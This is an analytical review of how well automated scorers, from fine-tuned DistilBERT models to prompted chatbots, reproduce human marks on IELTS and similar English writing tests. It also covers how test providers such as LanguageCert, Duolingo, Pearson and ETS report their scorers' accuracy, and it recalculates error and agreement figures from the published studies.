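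### Was the rule-based scorer worse than the mean?

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske conclude from the negative R² values that both sets of rules did worse than predicting the mean score. This is true of the 100 test essays, but by small margins. The original rules had 2.4% more squared error than the mean, and the revised rules had 0.5% more.

With only 100 essays, both values are well within one standard error of zero, so they don't prove that the rules were worse than a constant guess. If that guess were the average score of 100 other essays, −0.0052 would typically become a small positive value.

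The R² values, exact matches and half-band accuracy provide no evidence that the bands shown to users were any more useful than a constant guess.

The rules may still have ranked essays with some accuracy. Suppose the program's scores were 0.3 times as spread out as the human scores and averaged half a standard deviation too low. An R² of −0.005 would then mean a correlation of 0.56. With the same spread but the right average, it would mean a correlation of only 0.14 (own calculation). In the first case, adding about half a band to every score would easily have improved the tool. The paper reports that the rules underrated strong essays but gives neither the average error nor the correlation, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

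### Checking the DistilBERT results

The DistilBERT model's correlation and R² are consistent with each other. The squared correlation is 0.361, only 0.007 above R², so errors in the average or spread of the model's scores barely lower R². Its average score differs from the human average by at most about a tenth of a band (own calculation).

The paper's box plots seem to conflict with its R². On the test essays, they give a median of 5.98 for the model and 6.49 for the human scores, a gap of about half a band. But the median of human scores given in half bands must be either a band or the midpoint between two, such as 6.25, so it can't be 6.49. If the published values are averages instead, R² could be at most about 0.12 with a gap that size (own calculation). Either these values or the R² must be wrong, or the box plots show different data.

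The small difference between r² and R² shows that the standard deviation of the model's scores was only about 0.5 to 0.7 times that of the human scores, although the paper describes the two spreads as similar. An essay that a human scored 8.5 would therefore get about 7.2 on average (own calculation), which is more than the "mild underprediction" the paper describes for higher bands.

The reported dataset sizes are also inconsistent. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske report 1,200 training essays and 300 test essays, but Nguyen found only 1,274 unique essays in the Kaggle collection. The paper also describes a split into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test essays, which would leave about 191 for testing. The other essays might be official samples, which the paper lists as a source for the platform, or they might be duplicates. If copies of the same essay were in both the training and test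 sets, the test results make the scorer look more accurate than it is.

The dataset almost certainly also includes many Task 1 answers. Manakina and Bogdanov (2026), in *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, counted 787 Task 2 essays in the collection, and Nguyen kept 710 after cleaning. Nguyen left out Task 1 because the collection doesn't include the charts and diagrams candidates had to describe. Without them, neither a program nor a person can check whether a description is accurate.

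### Would it be fit for a real test?

The DistilBERT model isn't accurate enough to be the only marker in a test. One essay in four was more than a band away from its human score. The correlation of 0.601 is below the usual minimum of 0.70, and R² is below the 0.40 to 0.84 we would expect from a second examiner, given the published reliabilities for TOEFL and IELTS.

Unreliable human scores might excuse some of this, but other programs have done better on the same collection:

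| Scorer | Test essays | r | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, Ramancauskas and Ramancauske | 300 | 0.601 | about 0.83 |
| DistilBERT, Nguyen | about 107 | 0.737 | 0.713 |
| BERT, Nguyen | about 107 | 0.785 | 0.632 |
| RoBERTa, Nguyen | about 107 | 0.809 | 0.706 |
| RoBERTa, Qiu and colleagues | 214 | 0.731 | 0.784 |

The RMSE in the first row is estimated from the MAE. The tests used different essays, and Nguyen trained each model only once, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, Nguyen's correlation of 0.809 suggests that the human scores have a reliability of at least 0.65. A perfect scorer would therefore have an R² of at least 0.65 (own calculation), well above that of the website's model.

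The scorer compares well with a language model that gets only instructions. Manakina and Bogdanov had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the collection's Task 2 essays with four kinds of prompt. Gemini's MAE ranged from about 0.85 to 1.55, depending mainly on whether the prompt included sample essays.

The model is weakest on strong essays, which it scores too low, and this matters to a candidate who needs 7.5 for a course. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske consider the problem less important on the grounds that most candidates want to pass, not get top marks, but IELTS has no general pass mark. They call for official IELTS examiners to validate the system. Until then, the website could show a range of bands instead of a single band. A range of one band either side of the prediction would have contained the human score for about three essays in four.

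### A feedback trial that the model marked itself

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske also tested whether the website's advice improves essays. They took 30 Task 2 essays from a Hugging Face collection and revised them in the style of five imaginary learners, six essays for each learner. For example, one learner corrected only grammar, spelling and punctuation, while another worked on coherence. The DistilBERT model scored each essay before and after revision.

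The average score rose from 6.724 to 6.784, and 23 of the 30 essays improved. A gain this consistent would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011), but it is only 0.06 of a band, about an eighth of the smallest step on the IELTS scale.

No human marked the revised essays, so the trial shows only that the revisions raised the model's own scores. The website chose its advice partly from measured features of the text, and the model used the same kind of features to predict the band, so revisions that follow the advice could raise the score without making the essay better.

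This also makes it hard to compare the types of revision. The conservative learner, who made safe edits and added no new ideas, gained 0.15 of a band on average. The learner who worked on coherence lost 0.05, and the paper concludes that coherence advice is riskier. But the model's scores don't take the end of an essay into account, so they may not reflect some of the improvements. Six essays per learner are also too few to separate the styles.

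The model may have been less accurate on these essays than in its main test. Qiu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same Kaggle collection and tested it on the same Hugging Face one. The correlation fell from 0.731 to 0.426, and the RMSE rose from 0.784 to 1.735. They attributed this to the two collections sharing no essay questions, though different marking standards could also have contributed. In a better trial, certified examiners would mark all 60 texts without knowing which were revised.

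## How closely language models reproduce human essay scores

Training the DistilBERT scorer took more than a thousand marked essays. A simpler option for learners is to paste an essay into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a band.

### Four free chatbots and 110 published answers

Sangia (2026), in *Low-Resource Strategies for IELTS Writing Preparation using Free Generative AI*, tested four free chatbots on 110 sample answers to IELTS Tasks 1 and 2 from the Cambridge practice books and the official IELTS website. Each answer has an official band, so the reference scores are much more trustworthy than those in the Kaggle collection. Sangia gave each chatbot the question and the answer, without the band descriptors, and asked for a single band.

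| Chatbot | Exact match | Half-band accuracy | One-band accuracy | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.5% | 40.9% | 72.7% | −0.92 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| Claude | 30.9% | 64.5% | 84.5% | −0.37 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 32.7% | 73.6% | 94.5% | −0.17 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini | 27.3% | 62.7% | 93.6% | −0.05 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Sangia doesn't report the RMSE, but it equals the square root of the sum of the squared figures in the two columns before it (own calculation). DeepSeek came closest to the official bands on every measure except the average error, where Gemini did better. ChatGPT scored 90 answers too low and 3 too high. It gave one essay a 3.0 when the official band was 6.0.

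R² is negative whenever the RMSE is larger than the standard deviation of the official bands. Sangia doesn't give that standard deviation, but does report four values of Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which has the same formula as the simplified QWK. Together with the average errors and their spread, these values imply a standard deviation between 0.70 and 1.20 (own calculation), so ChatGPT's R² was at most 0.04 and probably negative.

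The true standard deviation is probably near the top of that range. *The Intersection of AI and Language Assessment* (Koraishi, 2024) used 55 Task 2 answers from the same kinds of source, and the official bands for those answers had a standard deviation of 1.14. The next table (own calculation) assumes the same standard deviation for Sangia's answers.

| Chatbot | Correlation | R² | R² after correcting the average |
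|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.59 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemini | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On this assumption, ChatGPT ordered the answers about as well as the other chatbots, and its poor results came mostly from marking too harshly. Without a correction, it did slightly worse on all three measures than giving every one of Koraishi's essays a 6.0, which would achieve 20% exact matches, 44% half-band accuracy and 75% one-band accuracy. Sangia suggests estimating a correction for each model from twenty marked answers. For ChatGPT, that correction would have a standard error of about 0.16 of a band, which is small compared with the 0.92-band severity it has to remove.

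The chatbots rank differently by concordance coefficient, with DeepSeek at 0.75, Claude at 0.72, Gemini at 0.62 and ChatGPT at 0.51. Claude ranks above Gemini despite its larger errors because this coefficient, like QWK, tends to be higher for programs that spread their scores widely. If the official standard deviation was 1.14, Claude's scores varied slightly more than the official bands, and Gemini's varied only half as much as the official bands. A learner who wants a score close to the official band would still do better with Gemini than with Claude, and Sangia also prefers Gemini.

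Sangia also counts the errors that fall outside the "limits of agreement", which are the average error plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. For all four chatbots, 5% or 6% of errors fall outside them. About 5% would do so for any scorer whose errors follow a normal curve, so this share doesn't measure accuracy. The limits are more informative, and DeepSeek's run from 1.5 bands too low to 1.2 bands too high. DeepSeek's RMSE is 0.71, while a second examiner as consistent as IELTS reports its examiners to be would have an RMSE of about 0.46 on answers this varied (own calculation).

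Some details of the paper contradict each other. The Gemini model is 1.5 Flash in the abstract but 2.0 Flash in the methods section, so it is unclear which one produced the scores. According to the results section, Claude scored 33 answers more than a band too low, yet only 17 of its scores were more than a band off in either direction. The 33 may include answers exactly one band too low. The discussion section lists ChatGPT's underestimates as 90%, but ChatGPT underestimated 90 of the 110 answers, which is 82%. The counts of exact, high and low scores do add up to 110 for every chatbot, so the main percentages are probably sound.

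A more serious concern is that the models may have been trained on these published answers and their bands. One model marked 90 of the 110 answers too low, which it wouldn't have done if it had recalled the official bands. Memorization could still have helped DeepSeek or Gemini.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o in earlier tests

Koraishi's study dates from November 2023, when ChatGPT ran on an early version of GPT-4. It is still useful because it includes all 55 pairs of scores, so readers can calculate the figures it leaves out. ChatGPT matched the official band exactly on 33% of essays, came within half a band on 71% and came within one band on 95%. Its RMSE was 0.67 and its R² 0.64 (own calculation). These results are very close to DeepSeek's in Sangia's test.

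ChatGPT's results were very different in Koraishi's and Sangia's studies. Koraishi found that its average band was 6.03, the same as the official average, whereas Sangia found it almost a band too low. Many of the answers probably overlap, since both researchers used official samples. But Koraishi told ChatGPT to act as an official IELTS examiner and apply the Task 2 rubric, while Sangia supplied no rubric and included Task 1 answers. The underlying model had probably changed too. We can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered, but a developer can't assume that one published result for ChatGPT will hold for another version or prompt.

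Qiu and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to score essays from the Kaggle collection, also tested two prompted models on 400 of the collection's Task 2 essays in 2024. They asked each model for two scores per essay and averaged them, starting again if the two differed by more than two bands. Some prompts included example essays from band 3 to band 9.

| Model | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
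| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-70B, with examples | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-70B, without examples | 0.63 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o ranked the essays almost as well as RoBERTa, but without fine-tuning to the human scale, its RMSE was at least a third higher. If the human scores had a standard deviation of about 1.04, as the practice website's results suggest for this collection, GPT-4o's R² was −0.02 with example essays and −0.18 without them (own calculation). The examples slightly reduced GPT-4o's errors but made Llama-3's much larger, so adding them by default is risky.

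### 99% accuracy with an average error of 0.62 bands

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) give the highest recent figures for IELTS Task 2 in *From Prompting to Preference Optimization*, which compares prompting with several kinds of fine-tuning. Their best system uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with four add-on networks, each fine-tuned for one of the IELTS criteria. Before scoring an essay, the system retrieves two essays with known bands for comparison. The paper reports 99.0% accuracy and an F1 score of 93.5% on 495 test essays. F1 combines two rates: the share of essays the program puts in a category that belong there, and the share of essays belonging in that category that the program puts there.

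Neither figure can be the rate of exact band matches, because the same system has a mean absolute error of 0.62, which adds up to about 307 bands over 495 essays. If 99% of the essays had the right band, the other five would have to be wrong by about 60 bands each, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 9. The paper describes accuracy as "overall classification performance" and doesn't give a tolerance in bands.

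The MAE and RMSE are easier to compare with other work. The human scores for the test essays had a standard deviation of 1.1, so an RMSE of 0.87 gives an R² of about 0.37 (own calculation), close to the result for the practice website's DistilBERT model. In their 2024 study, Qiu and colleagues got a lower RMSE, 0.77, by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same Hugging Face collection, though their test essays were different. The "accuracy" in the table means little here, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without examples, has an accuracy of 96% but an RMSE of 1.50, which implies an R² of −0.85.

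The labels also have weaknesses. The overall bands came with the Hugging Face collection, and the paper doesn't establish that certified examiners awarded them. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the scores for the four criteria. Nguyen and colleagues gave it each essay's overall band and asked for four scores that averaged as close to that band as possible. A system trained on those scores learns how Gemini splits a given band into criterion scores, which may differ from how an examiner would judge grammar or vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these labels aren't "gold-standard human judgments".

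The comparison between methods is also unreliable. In eight rows of the results table, the accuracy and RMSE figures are identical to the correlations and RMSEs that Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, but the correlations are labelled "accuracy" and two of the RoBERTa results are labelled GPT-2. In all eight rows, the MAE is 0.7 times the RMSE, and F1 is 1.1 times the accuracy minus 0.5, apart from rounding (own calculation). Results measured on real essays wouldn't follow such formulas. Another row has an RMSE of 0.94 and an MAE of 1.02, which is impossible because RMSE can't be lower than MAE.

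The table does not support using Nguyen and colleagues' best system for high-stakes scoring, although they suggest it is the better choice. Its typical error is about as large as that of the free chatbots in Sangia's test, and its reference scores are less reliable.

### Why published agreement ranges from 0.00 to 0.97

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies of generative models from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK was available for 38 and ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with many values below the usual pass mark of 0.70. Another 22 reported only correlations, from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on language models to score essays, although some do well in particular settings.

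They did not calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results so differently. Some published only their best result, while others gave the full range over dozens of prompts and models. Results could vary as widely within one study as between studies. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

The studies in the collection mostly tested older models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher when the prompt contained a detailed rubric and example essays. Li and colleagues treat both patterns as impressions because few studies changed one thing at a time.

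Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, ran a more controlled comparison, giving six models the same rubric and instructions for two sets of American school essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition and one set by university students learning English. On the school essays, the two human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, but no model got above 0.30 with them. The best result on the learners' essays was 0.34.

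The correlations were less bad. Llama 3 reached 0.57 on one of the school sets, where its QWK was below 0.30. A gap this large means that much of the disagreement came from how the model used the scale, which a developer could partly correct with some marked essays. That correction would leave the correlation at 0.57, well below the 0.72 between the human raters.

Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-4.1 had smaller errors than GPT-5 mini on the learners' essays but larger ones on the school essays. Llama 4 Scout agreed with the human raters more than earlier Llama models did on the learners' essays but less on the school essays. Mathew and colleagues conclude that general improvements in language models don't necessarily carry over to essay scoring. Their evidence is limited because GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, while GPT-4.1 is a full-size model. Comparing the best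 model from each generation might have shown steadier progress.

Models from the same family often agreed with each other more closely than with the human raters. The common advice to learners to check a score with a second model, which Sangia repeats, is therefore less useful when both models come from the same family. If two GPT models both give an essay 6.0, they may be making the same mistake. A model from another company is a better check, though it may also make some of the same mistakes.

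*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports the opposite result. GCSEs are national exams that pupils in the United Kingdom take at 16. The study tested general-purpose models, without extra training, on 32,534 mock exam answers from five subjects. Two examiners had marked each answer. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, and the models also did well on English essays. All three authors work for Medly AI, which has an interest in automated marking.

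Part of that lead may come from the reference score. Fox and colleagues compare the models with the examiners' consensus, and Uto's ceilings show that beating human agreement on such a reference doesn't prove that a program makes smaller errors than one examiner. The exam questions also differ from an IELTS essay. Many have a mark scheme that lists which points earn credit, and checking an answer against that list is easier for a model than rating the range of vocabulary as "wide" or "sufficient".

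These differences make it reasonable to believe both studies. Fox and colleagues show that a general model given a rubric can agree well with human scores on some exams, while Mathew and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so. Neither result shows how well a model would do on IELTS essays marked by certified examiners.

### Prompts that do worse than a constant guess

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested how much the instructions matter. They used 153 psychology essays by undergraduates at three British universities, marked on a percentage scale. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored every essay with 27 different prompts, which combined three versions of three ingredients:

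- The criteria: no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- Information about typical marks: none, the usual share of essays in each grade, or that share plus a warning that language models avoid extreme marks.
- The method: give a mark directly, judge several aspects before giving one, or choose a grade first and weigh the evidence for it.

The study compared every combination with always guessing the average mark at that university. The RMSEs below are in percentage points, and we calculated the R² values from them.

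| University | Constant guess, RMSE | Best combination, RMSE | R² | Worst combination, RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | 5.84 (Gemini) | 0.29 | 10.94 (Claude) | −1.48 |
| B | 11.44 | 9.74 (GPT) | 0.28 | 13.89 (Gemini) | −0.47 |
| C | 7.02 | 6.40 (Gemini) | 0.17 | 10.19 (Claude) | −1.11 |

Gemini produced the best result at two universities and the worst at the third, University B. The worst result came from a prompt with the full rubric, while the best result at University C came from a prompt with no rubric. The choice of rubric mattered most for Gemini, explaining 57% of the variation between prompts, while the scoring method mattered most for GPT (35%) and Claude (32%). These percentages are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model, and the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 29% to 78%.

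Even the best results are modest, and they are probably too favourable. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst combinations on the same essays they used to measure them, with only about 50 essays per university, so some of the winning prompts did well partly by chance. The researchers set aside 611 other essays for a later test and describe the gap between best and worst as an upper bound.

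A bad prompt seems mainly to shift or stretch a model's scale. At universities A and C, the worst R² was below −1, which suggests that the model's average score was wrong or its scores were too spread out, unless it ranked essays almost at random or backwards. Corsi and colleagues note that a shift of two or three marks per essay can noticeably raise a group's RMSE. Mathew and colleagues found that different prompts for the same model generally changed the scores but kept the essays in much the same order. If prompts mainly affect the scale, rewriting them is partly a way to calibrate the scorer, which can be done more directly by adjusting its scores using marked essays.

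The number of human-scored essays needed for calibration depends on the task. Rangel and Davalos combined language models' scores with essay length and reached a QWK of 0.758 using 100 human-scored essays, and 0.716 using 25. Two human raters reached 0.745. But a calibrated scorer that used only length beat every language model used on its own, so the agreement came largely from length.

The three universities also took part in a larger study with the same models, which the University of Cambridge (2026) announced in May. Its 761 essays came from 125 students who volunteered coursework and exam answers from 2022 to 2025. The models gave the same degree class as the human markers, such as a first or a 2:1, between 35% and 65% of the time. If marks follow a normal curve with the mean of 63.5 and standard deviation of 10.1 that Corsi and colleagues report for these essays, calling every essay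 a 2:1 would be right about 38% of the time (own calculation), so the bottom of the models' range is no better than a constant guess.

Psychology essays test knowledge of the subject as well as writing, so these percentages don't apply to an English test. Scores on an English test are probably also sensitive to the prompt, given how differently ChatGPT scored IELTS answers for Koraishi and Sangia. A practice website that changes its prompt, or whose supplier changes the model, should measure the average error and RMSE again before showing anyone a band.

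### Newer models than the studies cover

Research on essay scoring is published long after the models it tests are released. Sangia's 2026 paper tests chatbots from 2024. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, a journal article from June 2026, compares ten models, from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of the studies above are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were current in April 2026.

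A search found no essay-scoring tests of the leading models released in the second half of 2026. These models may score essays much better than their predecessors, but a developer who wants to use one for IELTS practice has no published error figures to rely on. A few hundred unpublished essays marked by certified examiners would be enough to measure a model's average error precisely. With 400 essays and errors as variable as DeepSeek's in Sangia's test, the standard error of that average would be about 0.03 of a band (own calculation).

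## What test providers report about their own scorers

Test companies can run benchmarks that outside developers can't, because they hold large numbers of answers written under exam conditions and employ trained examiners to mark them. Their studies are the most relevant evidence on whether a program can score a high-stakes test, but the companies are judging a product they sell.

### Who marks the writing

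| Test | Main marker of the writing | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS | Human examiners | Examiners mark every script |
| LanguageCert Academic (December 2025) | Human examiners | Two mark each script, and a Chief Examiner reviews large disagreements |
| PTE Academic | Program | Experts also review parts of each essay |
| TOEFL iBT | Program | Human ratings train the program, and raters check its work |
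| Duolingo English Test | Program | Proctors look at answers that the software flags |

TOEFL has changed the most. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) states that an AI engine scores the Writing answers, while human ratings train it and provide "oversight". According to TOEFL Resources, a website that follows the test, a human and a program previously both scored every answer. The site quotes an ETS document, apparently about TOEFL, in which human raters now only "review a sample of the machine-scored responses". Answers outside that sample no longer receive a human score that could reduce the effect of the program's errors.

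PTE Academic has moved towards more human marking. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, AI scores every essay, and an expert also reviews its content, structure and general range of language before the score is final. The list for human review doesn't include grammar or vocabulary. The essay counts for about 31% of the Writing score, according to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. Two summary tasks count for another 46%, and typing out dictated sentences makes up the rest.

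PTE candidates can also ask for a rescore. Two human raters then mark every extended answer again, and a third settles any differences. The new result replaces the old one, even if it is lower.

Duolingo has its proctors review answers that the software flags as off-topic or gibberish, to catch those that shouldn't get a normal score. The proctors don't re-mark the others.

### LanguageCert's trial on 2,394 candidates

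LanguageCert's academic writing test resembles IELTS Writing. Candidates have about 50 minutes to describe a graph or table in 150 to 200 words and write an essay of about 250 words. Two examiners mark each task from 0 to 8 on each of four criteria, for a maximum of 32 points, and the task score is the average of their marks. A Chief Examiner reviews the roughly 10% of scripts where the two marks are too far apart.

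In *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) compared these final human scores with a program's scores for the same scripts. LanguageCert published the study in December 2025 as the first of three phases.

The program combines a fine-tuned version of BERT with measured features such as sentence length, readability and vocabulary variety. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, then uses both to score each criterion.

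| | Task 1, examiners | Task 1, program | Task 2, examiners | Task 2, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 2,389 | 2,389 | 2,394 | 2,394 |
| Average score | 18.10 | 17.65 | 18.03 | 17.66 |
| Standard deviation | 6.24 | 5.37 | 6.17 | 5.35 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest score | 32 | 28 | 32 | 27 |

The rank correlation between the program's and the examiners' total scores was 0.87 on both tasks, above the target of 0.80 that Coniam and colleagues had set. Rank correlation compares the order of the scripts and ignores the distances between scores. For single criteria it ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, except for organisation and coherence, at 0.75 and 0.76. The researchers plan to look at organisation again with more raters.

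The paper doesn't report R², but it can be estimated from the table if the rank correlation is used as r. On Task 1, the program's spread was 0.86 times the examiners' (k), and its average was 0.07 standard deviations below theirs (b). The formula R² = r² − (r − k)² − b² gives 0.757 − 0.000 − 0.005, or about 0.75. Task 2 gives the same result. The program's spread is almost exactly the one that minimises squared error, and its severity lowers R² very little.

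An R² of 0.75 is more than twice the practice website's 0.354, but it still means an RMSE of about 3.1 points out of 32, half the standard deviation of the human scores (own calculation). For IELTS bands with a standard deviation of one band, the same R² would mean an RMSE of half a band.

The program gave no script more than 28 points, although examiners gave up to 32. This wouldn't affect a candidate who needs a middling score, but anyone whose course required 29 points on a task would have failed if the program had been the only marker.

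### What the 1.5% discrepancy rate means

LanguageCert sends a script to the Chief Examiner when two marks differ by more than a set amount. The program's score and the final human score differed by more than that amount on 37 Task 1 scripts (1.55%) and 38 Task 2 scripts (1.59%). Coniam and colleagues contrast these rates with 10% for pairs of examiners.

The comparison favours the program because its score was set against either an average of two examiners or the Chief Examiner's decision, and both contain less random error than one examiner's mark. If examiners' errors follow a normal curve, a third examiner as consistent as the first two would differ from their average by more than the threshold on about 6% of scripts, compared with 10% for two individual examiners (own calculation). The program's 1.5% is still clearly lower, so on this measure it seems to make fewer large errors than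 a single examiner. Coniam and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the program with moderated scores, and leave the comparison with individual examiners to the second phase.

They don't publish the threshold. If it applies to the total score and the program's errors follow a normal curve, an RMSE of 3.1 and a discrepancy rate of 1.5% imply a threshold of about 7.5 points, nearly a quarter of the scale. Giving every script the average score would keep the error within that threshold about 77% of the time (own calculation). The low discrepancy rate therefore means that very large errors are rare, but a script's score could still be 6 points off without anyone reviewing it.

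### Which scripts the program saw

Before training the program, LanguageCert removed scripts it considered unsuitable for automated scoring: those that were blank, scored zero, had few real English words or a lot of repetition, or had fewer than 85 different words. The last rule could exclude genuine work by weak writers. A 150-word Task 1 answer falls below the limit if 66 or more of its words are repeats, which isn't unusual in simple English.

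Coniam and colleagues mention removing only five scripts from the comparison with examiners, all from Task 1 and all truncated, empty or otherwise impossible to analyse. The remaining sample includes scripts that examiners gave only 1 or 2 points. The paper doesn't explain how LanguageCert would mark scripts that fail the other checks in a live test, though presumably a human would have to.

The possible overlap with the training data is a bigger problem. LanguageCert trained this version of the program on 2,232 scripts and set aside 558 for testing. The paper doesn't make clear whether any of the training scripts were also among the 4,783 in the comparison. If all of them were, they would make up 47% of the comparison, and the correlation of 0.87 would overstate how well the program scores new scripts. Separate results for the 558 test scripts would avoid this problem. LanguageCert used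 MAE, RMSE and QWK to evaluate the program during development, but the paper doesn't report the results.

The study also used a many-facet Rasch model, which found almost no difference in severity between the program and the examiners. That fits the small gap in the averages, though the details need correcting:

- The model used 39,240 ratings, but 2,394 candidates with two tasks, four criteria and two markers can supply only 38,304 (own calculation).
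- The paper counts 21 ratings that were more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction and 79 that were more than three. Every rating in the second group should also be in the first.
- It takes a marker "reliability" of 0.91 as a sign of consistency. In a Rasch analysis, this figure shows how dependably the model can tell the markers' severities apart, so a high value is not in itself good news. Here it reflects a tiny difference measured on a very large sample.

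None of this changes the estimated R², which comes from the averages, spreads and rank correlation. Coniam and colleagues don't claim that the study alone justifies using the program. The second phase will compare the program with several independent examiners, and the third will test whether it is fair to different groups.

### Duolingo's figures

*Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of Duolingo's scorer, although its main subject is GPT-4. All four authors worked for Duolingo. The essays were answers to short prompts, written in five minutes. The scorer in Duolingo's live test at the time was trained on hundreds of thousands of such essays, using 85 measured features.

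Two trained raters placed 1,961 new essays on a scale with six CEFR levels and a zero for unscorable answers. On the 389 essays that both rated, their QWK was 0.87. The live scorer's QWK with one of the raters was 0.84.

Yancey and colleagues chose the essays so that all levels were well represented, because a random sample would have contained too few very weak and very strong ones. This is a sensible way to test a program across the scale, but both figures would probably be lower among ordinary candidates, who cluster around B1 and B2.

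A program with a QWK of 0.84 can also give many essays a different level from the human rater. In the study's seven language groups, the standard deviation of the human ratings ranged from 1.04 to 1.56 levels. If the overall standard deviation was about 1.3, and the program's scores had the same average and spread, the average squared difference was about 0.54. The program and the rater would then have agreed on the exact level for roughly half of the essays (own calculation). Two humans with a QWK of 0.87 would agree only slightly more often.

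Duolingo (2025) gives newer figures in its technical manual. Across 2,460 test sessions, its writing scorer had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 between two humans. The raters all had at least five years' experience teaching English to adults and had to pass a certification test.

The two correlations aren't quite comparable, because the first uses a candidate's average human rating over one or two answers, while the second uses single answers. Averaging cancels some random error, so the program would probably fall further behind the humans on single answers. Duolingo has also added a writing task, a summary of a conversation, since it collected the data.

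The manual also reports a reliability of 0.93 for the Writing score, based on people who took the test twice within a week. The standard error is 6.23 points on the scale from 10 to 160, a little more than one step. These figures show that candidates get similar scores on both attempts, but a program that only counted words could be consistent too, so they don't show whether examiners would agree with the scores.

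### PTE Academic and the problem of memorised essays

In a white paper on automated scoring, Pearson (2019) reports a correlation of 0.88 between human and program scores for writing, and 0.87 between pairs of human raters. The data came from a field test with more than 10,000 test takers and 50,000 written answers. Pearson ran the field test to prepare the exam and train the program, so the data seem to date from before the exam's launch in 2009. Pearson assigned the answers at random to more than 200 raters from three countries, which limits the influence of any one harsh marker.

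Both correlations are for total scores, which add up a candidate's marks for grammar, vocabulary, content and so on across every writing task. Errors on separate marks partly cancel in a total, so agreement on a single essay would be lower. The white paper also describes validation studies on answers "never seen by the machine", but doesn't make clear whether the 0.88 comes from one of them. Pearson has since revised the exam and added the human reviews. Its evidence page highlights the 0.88 without the human figure needed to interpret it.

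The human reviews arose because some candidates memorise an all-purpose essay and insert the topic where it fits. One such template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology". Correlations on ordinary essays would not show whether a scorer is vulnerable to these templates. According to *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), Pearson has used a second program since 2022 to estimate how much of an answer comes from known templates. Until the human reviews began, an answer above a set limit automatically scored zero.

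Pearson tested this detector on 2,000 randomly chosen essays, which two human raters also checked for templates. The raters agreed on only 1,530 (76.5%). Of those, the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had. Pearson's researchers re-examined those 16 and decided the detector was right about all of them, so they reported no false alarms.

That conclusion is too generous to the program. The second review covered only cases where the program had flagged a candidate and the raters hadn't, and the reviewers already knew the program's result. The paper also doesn't report how many memorised essays the program missed, or how it handled the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed. Hughes and Clesham reasonably conclude from the disagreement that humans should make the borderline decisions, with access to the program's evidence.

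### TOEFL's figures are for an older test

In data from 2006–07, Attali and colleagues found that e-rater's scores correlated better with a human rater's than a second human's did. This was strong evidence at the time for using e-rater alongside a human rater, but it provides little evidence about the 2026 test, which has different writing tasks and in which the program does most of the scoring.

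ETS's FAQ for teachers gives no agreement figures and doesn't name the engine. ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024) lists the steps in the process, including a pilot test, statistical checks and a review for bias. A university could reasonably ask ETS for the results of those steps on the new tasks.

### What the published figures leave out

| Test | Data | Measure | Program with humans | Human with human |
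|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL (e-rater) | 2006–07, single essays | Correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| PTE Academic | Field test, total over all writing tasks | Correlation | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Duolingo | 2023 study, single short essays | QWK | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Duolingo | 2025 manual, one or two answers per person | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| LanguageCert | 2025 study, total for one task | Rank correlation | 0.87 | Not given |

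Readers can't use the table to rank the programs, because the measures, tasks and candidates all differ. A program that agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other may still have room to improve. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.87, a perfect scorer would correlate at about 0.93 with either rater (own calculation).

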